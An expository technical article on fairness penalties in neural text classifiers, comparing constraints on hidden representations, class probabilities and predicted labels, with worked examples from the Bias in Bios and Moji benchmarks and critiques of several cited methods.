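# Fairness constraints on hidden representations versus predicted labels in neural text classifiers

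## Text classifiers, group fairness and the places where a penalty can act

A text classifier sorts documents into a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label a tweet as positive or negative, a comment as toxic or acceptable, or a short biography by occupation. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, using any regularities that help fit those examples, including ones tied to gender or dialect. As a result, a classifier can recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Group fairness requires such results to be the same across groups. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, trace the usual measures of group fairness to disparate impact, a notion found in the law of several countries.

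Some remedies change how the classifier is trained. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on the labelled examples. A fairness penalty is a second number, added to the loss, that grows when the classifier treats groups differently. The designer can compute the penalty on the predicted labels, the class probabilities behind them, or the vectors inside the network from which both are derived. The common definitions of fairness concern the predicted labels, but training cannot use these because of the network's last step, which turns probabilities into labels.

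### From a biography to a label

An invented biography reads, "She trained in Leeds and has spent ten years on a cardiac ward, where she now supervises the night staff." The correct label is nurse.

An encoder first turns the text into a vector. The experiments most relevant here use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which produces 768 numbers for each biography. The experimenters freeze BERT's weights and train only a small network on top of it, a multilayer perceptron. Each layer of this network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds an offset and applies a simple function, here the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is the biography's hidden representation, a vector of 300 numbers that need not mean anything individually to a person.

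The output layer then combines those 300 numbers into one raw score per occupation. These scores are the logits. Suppose for brevity that there are only three occupations and that the logits are 4 for nurse, 3 for physician and 1 for surgeon. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all classes j

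This gives about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The last step, argmax, picks the class with the highest probability and discards the rest. Its output is the hard label, nurse, or (1, 0, 0) as a vector. The hard label would be the same if the probability of nurse were 0.999.

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023) describe the perceptron in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence* as having three layers, but their list of settings gives one hidden layer of 300 units. The perceptron presumably has two hidden layers and an output layer, since they also compare its first hidden layer with its last.

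### Measuring unfairness

The sensitive attribute is the group membership, such as gender or dialect, across which one compares outcomes. Two definitions of fairness dominate the work on text. Demographic parity holds when the classifier predicts each class at the same rate in every group. With A for the attribute and Ŷ for the predicted label, P(Ŷ = nurse | A = woman) has to equal P(Ŷ = nurse | A = man). Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate, the share of texts truly in a class that the classifier labels correctly, is the same in every group. With Y for the true label, P(Ŷ = nurse | Y = nurse, A = woman) has to equal P(Ŷ = nurse | Y = nurse, A = man).

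A dozen biographies are enough to see the two definitions diverge.

| Group | True occupation | Texts | Labelled nurse | Labelled surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Nurse | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Women | Surgeon | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Men | Nurse | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Men | Surgeon | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The classifier labels five of six women and two of six men as nurses, so it violates demographic parity by a wide margin. A classifier that made no mistakes would also violate it, labeling four of six women and two of six men as nurses, because more of the women in this sample are nurses. The perfect classifier would satisfy equal opportunity, but the actual one does not, because its true positive rates differ between women and men. For nurses, the rate is 4/4 among women and 1/2 among men, a gap of 0.5; for surgeons, it is 1/2 among women and 3/4 among men, a gap of 0.25.

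To get a single figure, researchers take the root mean square of the gaps over all classes, subtract it from one and multiply by 100:

fairness score = 100 × (1 − √((0.5² + 0.25²) / 2)) ≈ 60.5

A score of 100 means no gap in any class. Because the gaps are squared, one large gap lowers the score more than two middling ones. Squaring also removes the direction of each gap, so a classifier that favours women in one occupation and men in another can score the same as one that favours men throughout. Every class counts equally, however few texts it has. *FairLib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a software library for fairness experiments, lists several ways of combining the gaps, including the plain average, which would give 62.5 here.

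A fairness score means little without the accuracy beside it. A classifier that labelled all twelve biographies "nurse" would have a true positive rate of 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons in both groups, so it would have no gaps and a perfect fairness score. In one setting that Leteno and colleagues tried in 2025, a sentiment classifier scored 99.5 on fairness with an accuracy of 50.4%, about what random guessing would achieve on two equally common classes. They had selected a version from the very start of training, before the network had learned anything.

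Researchers also report a combined figure, the distance to optimum (DTO), which treats accuracy and fairness as the two coordinates of a point and measures the straight-line distance to an ideal point. Lower is better. Papers define the ideal point in two ways. The published version of FairLib uses 100% accuracy and a fairness score of 100. An earlier preprint on the same library, *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), describes it as the best accuracy and fairness achievable on the dataset, and Leteno's group similarly uses the best values that any compared model reached. Under the second definition, a model's DTO depends on which models it is compared with. In the 2025 paper, the same model, with 75.2% accuracy and a fairness score of 91.4, has a DTO of 4.29, 1.00 or 1.17 depending on the table, and its distance from the 100/100 point would be about 26.2. DTO values are therefore comparable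 only within a single table.

Unlike these measures, which use labels, leakage is measured on the hidden representation. To measure it, one freezes the trained classifier, collects its hidden vectors and trains a separate network, the attacker, to predict the sensitive attribute from them. The attacker's accuracy is the leakage. With two equally large groups, 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that the attacker identifies the group every time. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, note that this is a lower bound, since they used the same attacker design for every model and a better one might recover more. They also found that non-linear attackers beat linear ones, so a linear attacker may miss information about the attribute that the vector contains.

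The definitions do not link leakage to the fairness score. The output layer might ignore group information that the hidden vector contains, or it might turn a small amount of that information into a large gap between groups.

### Bias in Bios and Moji

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. Bias in Bios (Bios) consists of brief online biographies, with 28 occupations as classes and gender, recorded as male or female, as the sensitive attribute. The usual split has 257,000 texts for training, 40,000 for validation and 99,000 for testing. The dataset changes slightly over time, as Shen and colleagues noted when they collected the texts again and found that a few biographies were no longer online. A classifier trained on Bios without any fairness penalty reaches 82.3% accuracy and a fairness score of 85.1. Its leakage is 98.0%, meaning that an attacker can predict gender from the hidden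 vector almost without error.

Moji contains 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 each for validation and testing. The task is to tell positive from negative sentiment, and the sensitive attribute is whether a tweet is in African American English or Standard American English. The sentiment label comes from the emoji in the tweet, which the dataset's makers then removed from the text. According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, a supervised model assigned the dialect label, so the attribute is a guess about the tweet's language and only indirectly about the author's ethnicity. The encoder is DeepMoji, a network pre-trained on 1.2 billion English tweets, which the experimenters again keep frozen. It represents each tweet as 2,304 numbers.

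The training set of Moji has a peculiarity that changes how one should read every result on it. Shen and colleagues give its composition, and the counts follow from the total of 100,000:

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Negative | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Each sentiment makes up half the training data and so does each dialect, but the combinations are deliberately uneven. The benchmark script *run_deepmoji_debiasing.sh* on GitHub trains sentiment models at four ratios between sentiment and dialect, from 0.5 (no skew) to 0.8 (the ratio in the table above). In the validation and test sets, all four combinations are equally common.

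A classifier that ignored what a tweet expresses and went by dialect alone, calling everything in African American English positive, would be right 80% of the time on the training set and 50% on the test set. A real classifier will mix this shortcut with cues of sentiment. The more it relies on the shortcut, the more accuracy it loses on the test set and the more differently it treats the two dialects. Without a penalty, the standard classifier gets 72.3% accuracy on Moji and a fairness score of only 61.2, close to the toy example above.

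A method that discourages the shortcut can therefore improve both figures. All eight methods that Han and colleagues ran on Moji did so, raising accuracy to between 73.3% and 75.7% and fairness to between 85.6 and 90.9. On Bios, accuracy mostly stayed within a point of the unpenalised 82.3%, and several methods lost a little. Shen and colleagues hypothesise that the skew explains the gains on Moji, because removing bias acts as a form of regularisation and makes the classifier more robust to the mismatch between training and test data. One of Han's eight methods lends this some support. It uses no penalty and only rebalances the groups within classes before training, but it reaches 75.4% accuracy on Moji, about the same as the others.

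The gain in accuracy is thus due, at least largely, to how the benchmark was built. If the test set had the same skew as the training set, the shortcut would help, and suppressing it would probably lower accuracy. The Bios results are better evidence of how much accuracy is lost to fairness constraints in ordinary use.

### The penalised objective and its two inputs

The methods at issue here train the classifier to minimise a sum:

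classification loss + β × fairness penalty

The classification loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for one text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. For the nurse above, with a probability of 0.705, the loss is about 0.35; at 0.999 it would be 0.001. The weight β sets how much the fairness penalty counts relative to the classification loss. At β = 0 the penalty has no effect, and as β grows, training lowers the penalty further even if classification errors increase.

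The loss can be computed for a single text, but the fairness penalty has to be computed over a batch, because a gap in true positive rates, or any other kind of unfairness between groups, can only be measured across multiple texts. Leteno's group uses batches of 128. Bios has 28 occupations and two genders, so a batch contains on average little more than two texts for each of the 56 combinations, and rarer occupations will often be missing altogether. Direct counts of correct predictions per group and class would be very noisy at that size, even if nothing else prevented their use.

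The penalty measures dependence between the classifier's output and the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity for every class means that the predicted label and the attribute are statistically independent, so knowing that someone is a woman does not help predict which label the classifier will choose. Equal opportunity requires that, among texts that truly belong to a class, the classifier's chance of being correct does not depend on the group. A penalty that is zero under independence and grows with dependence is therefore a natural candidate. Both the output and the attribute can enter the penalty in more than one form.

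The penalty can use either the classifier's hard label, nurse, or the hidden vector of 300 numbers from which the classifier derived it. (Logits and probabilities lie in between.) For the attribute, the penalty can also use either a hard label or a hidden vector. The hard label is either the dataset's annotation or the prediction of an attribute model, a second network trained beforehand to predict the attribute from the text. The hidden vector comes from inside that attribute model. These choices give four combinations.

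| | Attribute as a hard label | Attribute as a hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a hard label | Matches the definition of demographic parity, but training cannot use it | Training cannot use it |
| Output as a hidden vector | Adversarial training, where a second network tries to recover the annotated attribute | Wasserstein Fair Classification, the method of Leteno's group |

The rows differ more fundamentally than the columns. Training makes small changes to the classifier's weights and follows their effect on the objective, but a hard label on the output side does not respond to small changes. A hard label on the attribute side causes no such trouble because it doesn't have to change during training. An annotation is fixed, and so is the attribute model's guess, since that model is frozen by the time the classifier trains. Leteno and colleagues make this point in 2025 when they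 replace the attribute model's hidden vector with its hard guess. Readers who start from the 2023 paper may be confused here because the corresponding sentence in Leteno and colleagues has the symbols for the two predictions reversed.

The choice between columns is thus an empirical question of which version of the attribute gives the more useful signal. The choice between rows is forced. Its drawback is that demographic parity and equal opportunity are conditions on labels, while a penalty in the lower row acts on a vector that the output layer has not yet turned into a label.

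## Why predicted labels give the training process no gradient

For each weight, training computes a derivative, which is how fast the objective rises as that weight alone increases, and then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Testing the weights one at a time would take too long, since there are 230,400 just between BERT's 768 numbers and a layer of 300 units. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes every derivative in a single pass from the output back to the input by multiplying together the derivatives of the successive steps. If one step has a derivative of zero, the derivatives for all the weights before it are also zero.

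Argmax, which turns the logits into a predicted label, is a step function. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a biography a logit of 2.0 for nurse and 1.9 for surgeon. Raising the surgeon logit by 0.05 leaves the label as nurse, while raising it by 0.11 changes the label to surgeon.

| Change to the surgeon logit | Logits (nurse, surgeon) | Probability of surgeon | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
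| None | 2.0, 1.9 | 0.475 | Nurse |
| +0.05 | 2.0, 1.95 | 0.488 | Nurse |
| +0.11 | 2.0, 2.01 | 0.502 | Surgeon |

The predicted label is constant except where the highest class scores tie and it jumps from one class to another, so its derivative is zero everywhere but at the tie, where it does not exist.

The same holds for any group rate computed from predicted labels. Suppose this biography is one of ten by female surgeons in the batch, and the classifier labels five of the other nine correctly. The true positive rate for women is then 0.5 when this biography's surgeon logit is below 2.0 and 0.6 when it is above. A larger batch would make the jumps smaller, but the rate would still be flat between them. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) state the general result in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. Limits on how often a classifier predicts a class are piecewise constant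 in the weights, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere. Increasing β does not help, because any multiple of zero is zero, so training with such a penalty would produce the same classifier as training without one.

Softmax, unlike argmax, is differentiable. In the table, the probability of surgeon changes with every change in the logit, at a rate of about 0.25 near the tie. Ordinary training relies on this, since the cross-entropy loss uses the probabilities and its gradient has to pass back through softmax. Leteno and colleagues are inconsistent on this point in 2025. In one passage they attribute the problem to "the non-differentiability of the softmax layer", and in another they attribute it to argmax, as Leteno and colleagues did in 2023. Argmax is the correct explanation, and the difference matters in practice because class probabilities would be as useless to training as labels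 are if softmax were the obstacle.

With two classes, argmax amounts to a cut-off at a probability of 0.5. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that this cut-off also makes a fairness constraint non-convex, so optimisation methods lose many of their guarantees.

### Why the attribute can stay a hard label

The chain rule shows why a hard label for the attribute does no harm. Let R(z, â) be a penalty computed from the classifier's hidden vector z and the attribute model's hard guess â. For a weight w of the classifier, the derivative is

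dR/dw = ∂R/∂z × dz/dw

The gradient has no term for â because â does not depend on w. Replacing z with the classifier's own hard label would make the last factor zero. Cross-entropy likewise uses a hard true label, 1 for nurse and 0 for everything else, and needs no derivative with respect to it. Leteno's group could therefore train with the attribute model's hard guess, although the resulting classifiers were less fair.

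This exemption no longer applies if the penalty is also supposed to train the attribute predictor. *InfoFair* (2021) proposes an end-to-end system in which one module predicts the sensitive attribute, and it replaces that module's one-hot output with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation.

### Estimating a gradient through the label

A designer who wants the penalty to depend on labels can compute it with argmax and use a made-up derivative for argmax. The simplest way to do this is the straight-through estimator, which treats the hard threshold on the backward pass as the identity function, whose derivative is 1. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton and describes it as "clearly a biased estimator", meaning that it is wrong on average and not just noisy. The estimate has the right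 sign with a single layer of units, but this is not guaranteed when it passes back through more hidden layers.

If a fairness penalty would fall when more women were labelled surgeons, a constant derivative makes training push just as hard on a biography with logits of 9 and 1 as on one with 2.0 and 1.9, although only the second is close to changing label. Multiplying by the slope of a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) would give more weight to close cases, but the 2013 experiments, which concerned units inside a network, went better without it. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), researchers use "straight-through" both for this crude substitution and for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model.

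In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) first draw a random label by adding independent Gumbel noise to each class's log-probability and taking the argmax, which selects each class with exactly its own probability. They then replace the argmax with a softmax and divide its inputs by a temperature τ. As τ approaches zero, the output approaches a hard label.

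The difficulty arises even without the noise. With the logits 2.0 and 1.9, nurse gets 0.525 at τ = 1, 0.731 at τ = 0.1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.01. The value at τ = 0.01 is nearly a label, but its derivative is only about 0.005, whereas a text at an exact tie would have a derivative of 25. Low temperatures thus give almost no gradient for most texts and a very large one for the few near a tie. High temperatures give steadier gradients, but the output is less like a label. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

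A hybrid method uses the hard label on the forward pass and the soft label on the backward pass. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) applies this method to a fairness measure. It rounds each sampled label to 0 or 1 to compute the measure and uses the unrounded value for the gradient. This makes it possible to train on a penalty computed from hard labels, but the gradient is biased.

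Score-function estimators, of which REINFORCE is the best known, avoid the bias. The classifier draws labels at random from its own probabilities, and the penalty f is computed on the draw. The method rests on an identity:

gradient of E[f(labels)] = E[f(labels) × gradient of log p(labels)]

This method needs only the derivative of the log-probabilities, which exists. Training makes draws with a high penalty less likely, and the gradient estimate is correct on average. But the estimate is very noisy, and Jang and colleagues report that this slows convergence. A fairness penalty probably makes the noise worse, because a batch of 128 biographies yields one penalty, which multiplies the gradient for every biography in the batch. The update for any one biography then depends largely on the labels the classifier drew for the other 127. Subtracting a baseline from the penalty reduces the noise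 but doesn't remove it.

Jang and colleagues compared these estimators on images of handwritten digits. In one task, a network with categorical units predicted the lower half of a digit from the upper half. The test loss was 73.1 with the score function, 61.8 with straight-through and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. However, *MuProp* (2015) introduces a less noisy unbiased estimator that clearly beat straight-through on some tasks. In Jang's tests with categorical units, it beat straight-through on one task and lost to it on the other. None of these tasks involved fairness, so the results are only a rough guide.

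Sampling labels at random may also not be worth the trouble here, because a deployed classifier uses argmax instead. Even if it did sample its labels, the expected share of women labelled surgeons would equal the average probability of surgeon among women, which training can differentiate exactly. For penalties on plain rates, sampling is therefore mostly a noisier way to penalize probabilities.

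### Counting labels without differentiating them

Cotter and colleagues use predicted labels in a way that needs no derivative. They replace the penalty with a constraint, for example that the rate of positive predictions for men must be within ten percent of the rate for women. The usual tool for constraints is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the amount g by which the classifier exceeds the limit. Training alternates between changing the classifier's weights to lower the loss plus λ × g and raising λ as long as g is positive. This makes λ act like a β that is adjusted automatically.

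Only the update to the model's weights needs the derivative of the constraint function g. The update to the multiplier λ needs the derivative of λ × g with respect to λ, which is g itself, and g can be computed by counting predicted labels. Cotter and colleagues therefore replace the cut-off with a smooth function, such as a sigmoid, when updating the weights, and use the actual predicted labels when updating λ. They call this the proxy-Lagrangian.

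Suppose the tolerated gap is 0.05, the smooth version of the gap is 0.04, and the gap in labels is 0.12. If both updates used the smooth gap, the constraint would appear to hold and λ would fall. When the λ update uses the gap in labels instead, the violation is 0.07, so λ rises and the classifier's updates put more weight on shrinking the smooth gap until the gap in labels is at most 0.05.

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) divide the work in the same way in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*. They also warn that, under their assumptions, a classifier that barely meets a constraint on a large training sample has only about an even chance of meeting it in the population the sample came from. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, tightening the constraint to raise that chance to 95% increased the error rate by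 about two percentage points.

Using the substitute in both updates can still work well. In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) match the groups' average outputs because the constraint on labels is not differentiable. On Adult, this cut the gap in predicted labels from 0.185 to 0.055 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On a dataset of bank customers, a fixed λ of 1 left the gap at about 0.45, while adjusting λ reduced it to 0.12.

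The proof for the proxy-Lagrangian covers a random mixture of classifiers. The system draws one of them for each text, so the same biography could get different labels on different occasions. The mixture may need one more classifier than there are constraints. Limiting the gap in both directions for 28 occupations takes 56 constraints, and hence up to 57 classifiers. The proof also assumes an optimiser that comes close to the best possible weights, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. In practice, Cotter and colleagues use ordinary gradient training, and they also try single classifiers, for which they offer no guarantee. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that there is still no algorithm with guarantees for this problem.

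### Reweighting groups and moving thresholds

Predicted labels can also determine which texts the classifier learns from. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ordinary loss and changes how often each group appears in the batches. In the earlier example of a dozen biographies, the classifier recognised all four female nurses but only one of the two male ones. FairBatch would raise the probability of drawing a male nurse by a fixed step and lower that of drawing a female nurse by the same amount. Training on the new mix has the same effect as giving errors on male nurses more weight in the loss. The measured gap determines only the direction of the step, so training never uses the derivative of a label.

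Roh and colleagues prove that, for a single gap between two groups, this procedure gets within one step of the best sampling ratio under conditions that convex losses usually meet. For neural networks, they offer only experimental evidence. With more than two groups, their implementation compares each group only with the next one on the list. Among four groups, gaps of 0.05 between neighbours could therefore add up to a gap of 0.15 between the first and last. The method also requires a group label for each training text.

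Group-wise losses compare groups within the training objective by penalising differences in their average cross-entropy, which is smooth, whereas the fairness definitions compare error rates. Two groups can have the same average cross-entropy but different error rates. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on both of two texts from one group, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 on two texts from another. The average cross-entropy is 0.51 in each group, so the penalty is zero, but the classifier labels both texts correctly in the first group and only one in the second.

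The last option is to train as usual and correct the decisions afterwards. Cotter and colleagues mention earlier work that adds a separate offset to the trained model's score for each group. For example, adding 0.15 to the surgeon logit for women would change the predicted label to surgeon for the biography with logits of 2.0 and 1.9. With two classes, each group needs only one offset, which a simple search on held-out texts can find without any gradient. With 28 occupations, there are many more offsets to choose. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates group thresholds on one part of the data and the resulting rates on another. However, the system must know each person's group at prediction time, which Wasserstein Fair Classification (WFC) does not require, and it may give two people with identical texts different labels.

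### Label-based methods beside a hidden-layer penalty

In 2025, Leteno's group set FairBatch and a group-wise loss named EO_GLB beside WFC.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.3 | 61.2 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 82.2 | 89.5 |
| Group-wise loss (EO_GLB) | 75.2 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 88.4 |
| WFC | 75.2 | 91.4 | 82.4 | 89.0 |

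FairBatch doesn't penalize the hidden vectors, yet its fairness score is within a point of WFC's on Moji and half a point higher on Bios, though its Bios results vary by more than half a point between runs. The comparison is slightly uneven because the FairBatch and EO_GLB models used a fine-tuned encoder and WFC used a frozen one. Still, these figures give little support to the claim that a designer who cannot differentiate predicted labels must constrain the hidden layer instead.

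Leteno and colleagues use hidden representations because argmax is not differentiable. This prevents them from adding a gap in predicted labels to the loss and differentiating it directly, but it is no reason to choose the hidden vector over the logits or the probabilities, which are just as differentiable and closer to the label. In 2023 they mentioned a practical advantage, that the hidden vector has a fixed size whatever the task, while the number of logits changes with the number of classes. That is convenient, but to justify preferring the hidden vector they would need either a guarantee that constraining it makes the labels fair or evidence that it gives better results than constraining the probabilities.

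## Class probabilities as a substitute for labels

The gap in positive prediction rates between two groups is the difference between two averages, in which each text counts as 1 if the classifier labels it positive and 0 otherwise. Only this 0-or-1 step lacks a useful derivative, so a designer can keep the rest of the definition and replace the step with a smooth function of the classifier's output, known as a surrogate or relaxation.

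With two classes, let t be the logit of the positive class minus the other logit, so that the label is positive when t is above zero. The gap in labels and its smooth version are

gap in labels = average of 1[t > 0] in group A − average of 1[t > 0] in group B

smooth gap = average of φ(t) in group A − average of φ(t) in group B

The indicator function 1[t > 0] equals 1 when t is positive and 0 otherwise, and φ is the surrogate. The penalty is the absolute value or the square of the smooth gap. For equal opportunity, the averages cover only texts whose true label is positive.

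| Function | Formula | t = −4 | t = −0.5 | t = 0.1 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1[t > 0] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | t | −4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + t) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Smoothed step | 1 − s(1 − s(t + 0.5)) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The smoothed step comes from *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025). It is a straight line clipped at 0 and 1, with its two corners rounded off using s(u) = ½(u + √(u² + μ)), a smooth version of max(u, 0), with μ = 0.01 in the table.

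With two classes, the sigmoid of t equals the softmax probability of the positive class, so penalising a difference in average probability means using the sigmoid surrogate. With 28 occupations, the probability p(k) can replace the indicator for class k.

The linear and hinge surrogates have no upper limit, so one text that the classifier is very confident about can outweigh several others. Early methods used unbounded surrogates despite this because a linear one keeps training convex for simple classifiers. Training a neural network is not convex anyway, so there is little reason to use an unbounded surrogate there.

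### Equal averages and unequal labels

Suppose a batch contains four texts from group A and four from group B. The classifier gives the group A texts positive-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and gives each group B text 0.525. Both groups average 0.525, so a penalty on the difference between their average probabilities is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier labels 25% of group A and 100% of group B as positive.

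| Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive labels | 0.250 | 1.000 | −0.750 |
| Average t (linear) | 0.245 | 0.100 | +0.145 |
| Average probability (sigmoid of t) | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0 |
| Average sigmoid of 10t | 0.263 | 0.731 | −0.468 |
| Average sigmoid of 50t | 0.250 | 0.993 | −0.743 |

The linear surrogate even gets the direction wrong. One confident text makes group A appear favoured, so training would lower group A's scores further or raise group B's.

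Multiplying t by a large number before applying the sigmoid makes the curve steeper and brings the smooth gap close to the real one. This has the same drawback as a low temperature in the Gumbel-softmax. With no scaling, the derivative for a text at 0.4 is 0.24. With a scale of 50, it is less than one ten-millionth, while for a text at 0.525 it is still about 0.33. The penalty would then affect only group B's texts, and training would close the gap by pushing them below the threshold, leaving group A no better off.

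### Lohaus's case against loose surrogates

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) argue in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that many published methods satisfy their smooth constraint without producing fair labels. Their simplest argument concerns the intercept, the constant that a classifier adds to every score. Raising it by 1 raises each group's average score by 1, so the linear surrogate, the gap between those averages, stays the same even though the labels can change completely. A large enough intercept gives everyone a positive label, which eliminates the gap in labels without changing the surrogate.

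Flexible classifiers make this problem worse because they can change the scores of a few texts by a large amount, which moves the average scores a lot but hardly changes the labels. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers with curved decision boundaries on 1,000 examples from the Adult income dataset. Tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the gap in labels unless they also penalised complexity strongly.

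Some earlier methods came with guarantees, but these are weak. One method bounds the gap in labels by the linear gap plus an error term, which its inventors check only after training. Lohaus and colleagues point out that by then one can count the labels directly. Another method bounds the indicator from above with a convex function and from below with a concave one. On a small synthetic dataset, no classifier could meet both limits unless the permitted gap was larger than 1.13. The gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee did not rule out any possible gap.

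Their experiments cover six datasets, none of them text. CelebA gives the clearest result. The task there is to predict from a list of attributes, such as hair colour, whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph, with sex as the sensitive attribute. These are averages over ten runs with a linear classifier and demographic parity as the target:

| Method | Linear gap | Gap in labels | Error rate |
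|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Linear surrogate | 0.02 | 0.21 | 16% |
| Cotter's method | 0.43 | 0.05 | 18% |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 19% |

The linear constraint removed nearly all of the linear gap but less than a fifth of the gap in labels. Cotter's method and Lohaus's SearchFair produced nearly fair labels while the linear gap stayed above 0.4, so a designer who went by the linear gap would have rejected both. On Adult, the linear constraint did remove the gap in labels when the classifier was linear, but only by giving practically everyone the same label. With curved boundaries, the constraint left a linear gap of only 0.02, but the gap in labels was 0.20, compared with 0.21 without any constraint.

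SearchFair keeps a convex surrogate but no longer relies on its value to measure fairness. It adds β times the signed smooth gap to the loss, so a large enough β makes the classifier favour the other group. For example, the classifier might favour men at β = 0 and women at β = 1. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the gap in labels changes continuously with β, so it must be zero somewhere between these values. SearchFair finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval, each time training a new classifier and counting its predicted labels. Ten halvings were enough in the experiments.

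The proof requires a strongly convex training problem, which rules out networks with hidden layers. Anyone can still try several values of β on a neural network and count the labels, but a small change in β is not guaranteed to have a small effect. The proof also applies to the whole population, not to the sample that the search uses.

The linear surrogate failed partly because Lohaus and colleagues chose the other settings by accuracy alone. When they instead picked the fairest classifier among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the linear methods matched SearchFair on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with a linear classifier. Selecting models by the gap in their predicted labels can evidently make up for much of a surrogate's looseness.

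### Closer approximations to the cut-off

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses a tighter surrogate, the hyperbolic tangent of c × max(0, t), which approaches the indicator as c grows. The paper sets c = 3 because larger values cause problems with the gradient. The function is flat for negative t, so the fairness penalty provides no gradient for texts below the threshold. In the example above, the three texts at 0.4 would again depend on the classification loss alone. On four datasets, a small neural network trained this way lost less accuracy than the competing methods, although some of those were fairer. The comparison does not isolate the surrogate's effect, because Padh and colleagues took the competitors' results from Lohaus's experiments with other kinds of classifier.

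Khatti and colleagues give a condition under which a small smooth gap ensures a small gap in labels. Suppose that φ is within γ of either 0 or 1 for every text, and that the smooth gap is at most ε. The gap in labels is then at most ε + 2γ, not ε + γ as they conclude, because each group's average φ can differ from its rate of positive labels by up to γ, in opposite directions for the two groups. If φ is 0.9 throughout one group and 0.1 throughout the other, the smooth gap is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, but the gap in labels is 1, which exceeds their limit of 0.9.

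Even with this correction, the condition shows that surrogates are reliable if the classifier is confident about nearly every text, or if scaling pushes φ towards 0 or 1. In the example with eight texts, the probability of 0.525 makes γ equal to 0.475, so the limit on the gap is 0.95, which is too high to be useful.

Khatti and colleagues then compared the limit they requested with the limit they achieved. They required the lower of two groups' positive rates to be at least a fraction δ of the higher one. (US employment law has a similar rule of thumb, with δ at four fifths.) They imposed this on the smooth rates as a constraint during training, with no penalty weight to tune, and then computed the ratio from the labels. They used a network with two hidden layers on the Adult dataset and a linear model on records of law students.

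Without scaling, the smoothed step came close to the requested ratio, but the sigmoid fell far short, probably because their t is a probability minus the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, t lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where the sigmoid ranges only from 0.38 to 0.62. Even a classifier that gave everyone in one group a probability of 1 and everyone in the other a probability of 0 would have a smooth ratio of 0.61, so requesting a ratio of 0.6 or less would have no effect. Over the same range of t, the smoothed step is nearly a straight line and roughly equals the probability itself. Plain average probabilities therefore worked fairly well on this data, despite the counterexample above. When Khatti and colleagues multiplied t by 50, the achieved ratios closely matched the requested ones for both functions.

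With a ratio of at least 0.8, the classifier reached 81.4% accuracy on Adult, where predicting that everyone is a low earner gives 75.6%. Adding a second fairness constraint lowered accuracy to 75.7%, barely above that baseline. Training was also slow. A run on Adult took over six hours on a laptop with the smoothed step, compared with two and a half hours with a linear surrogate.

Most work on text uses a weighted penalty rather than a constraint. When Khatti and colleagues made this substitution in the same experiments, increasing the weight β did not always reduce unfairness on the law-school data, so the value of β that gives a particular gap has to be found by trial.

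### Matching the whole distribution of outputs

All these surrogates are designed for one threshold, but the users of a classifier may later choose another. A content moderator, for instance, might raise the threshold for removing a comment from 0.5 to 0.8. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019), Jiang and colleagues proposed matching the entire distribution of outputs across groups, which makes the positive rates equal at every threshold. Leteno's group later used the same name for a method that constrains hidden vectors instead of outputs.

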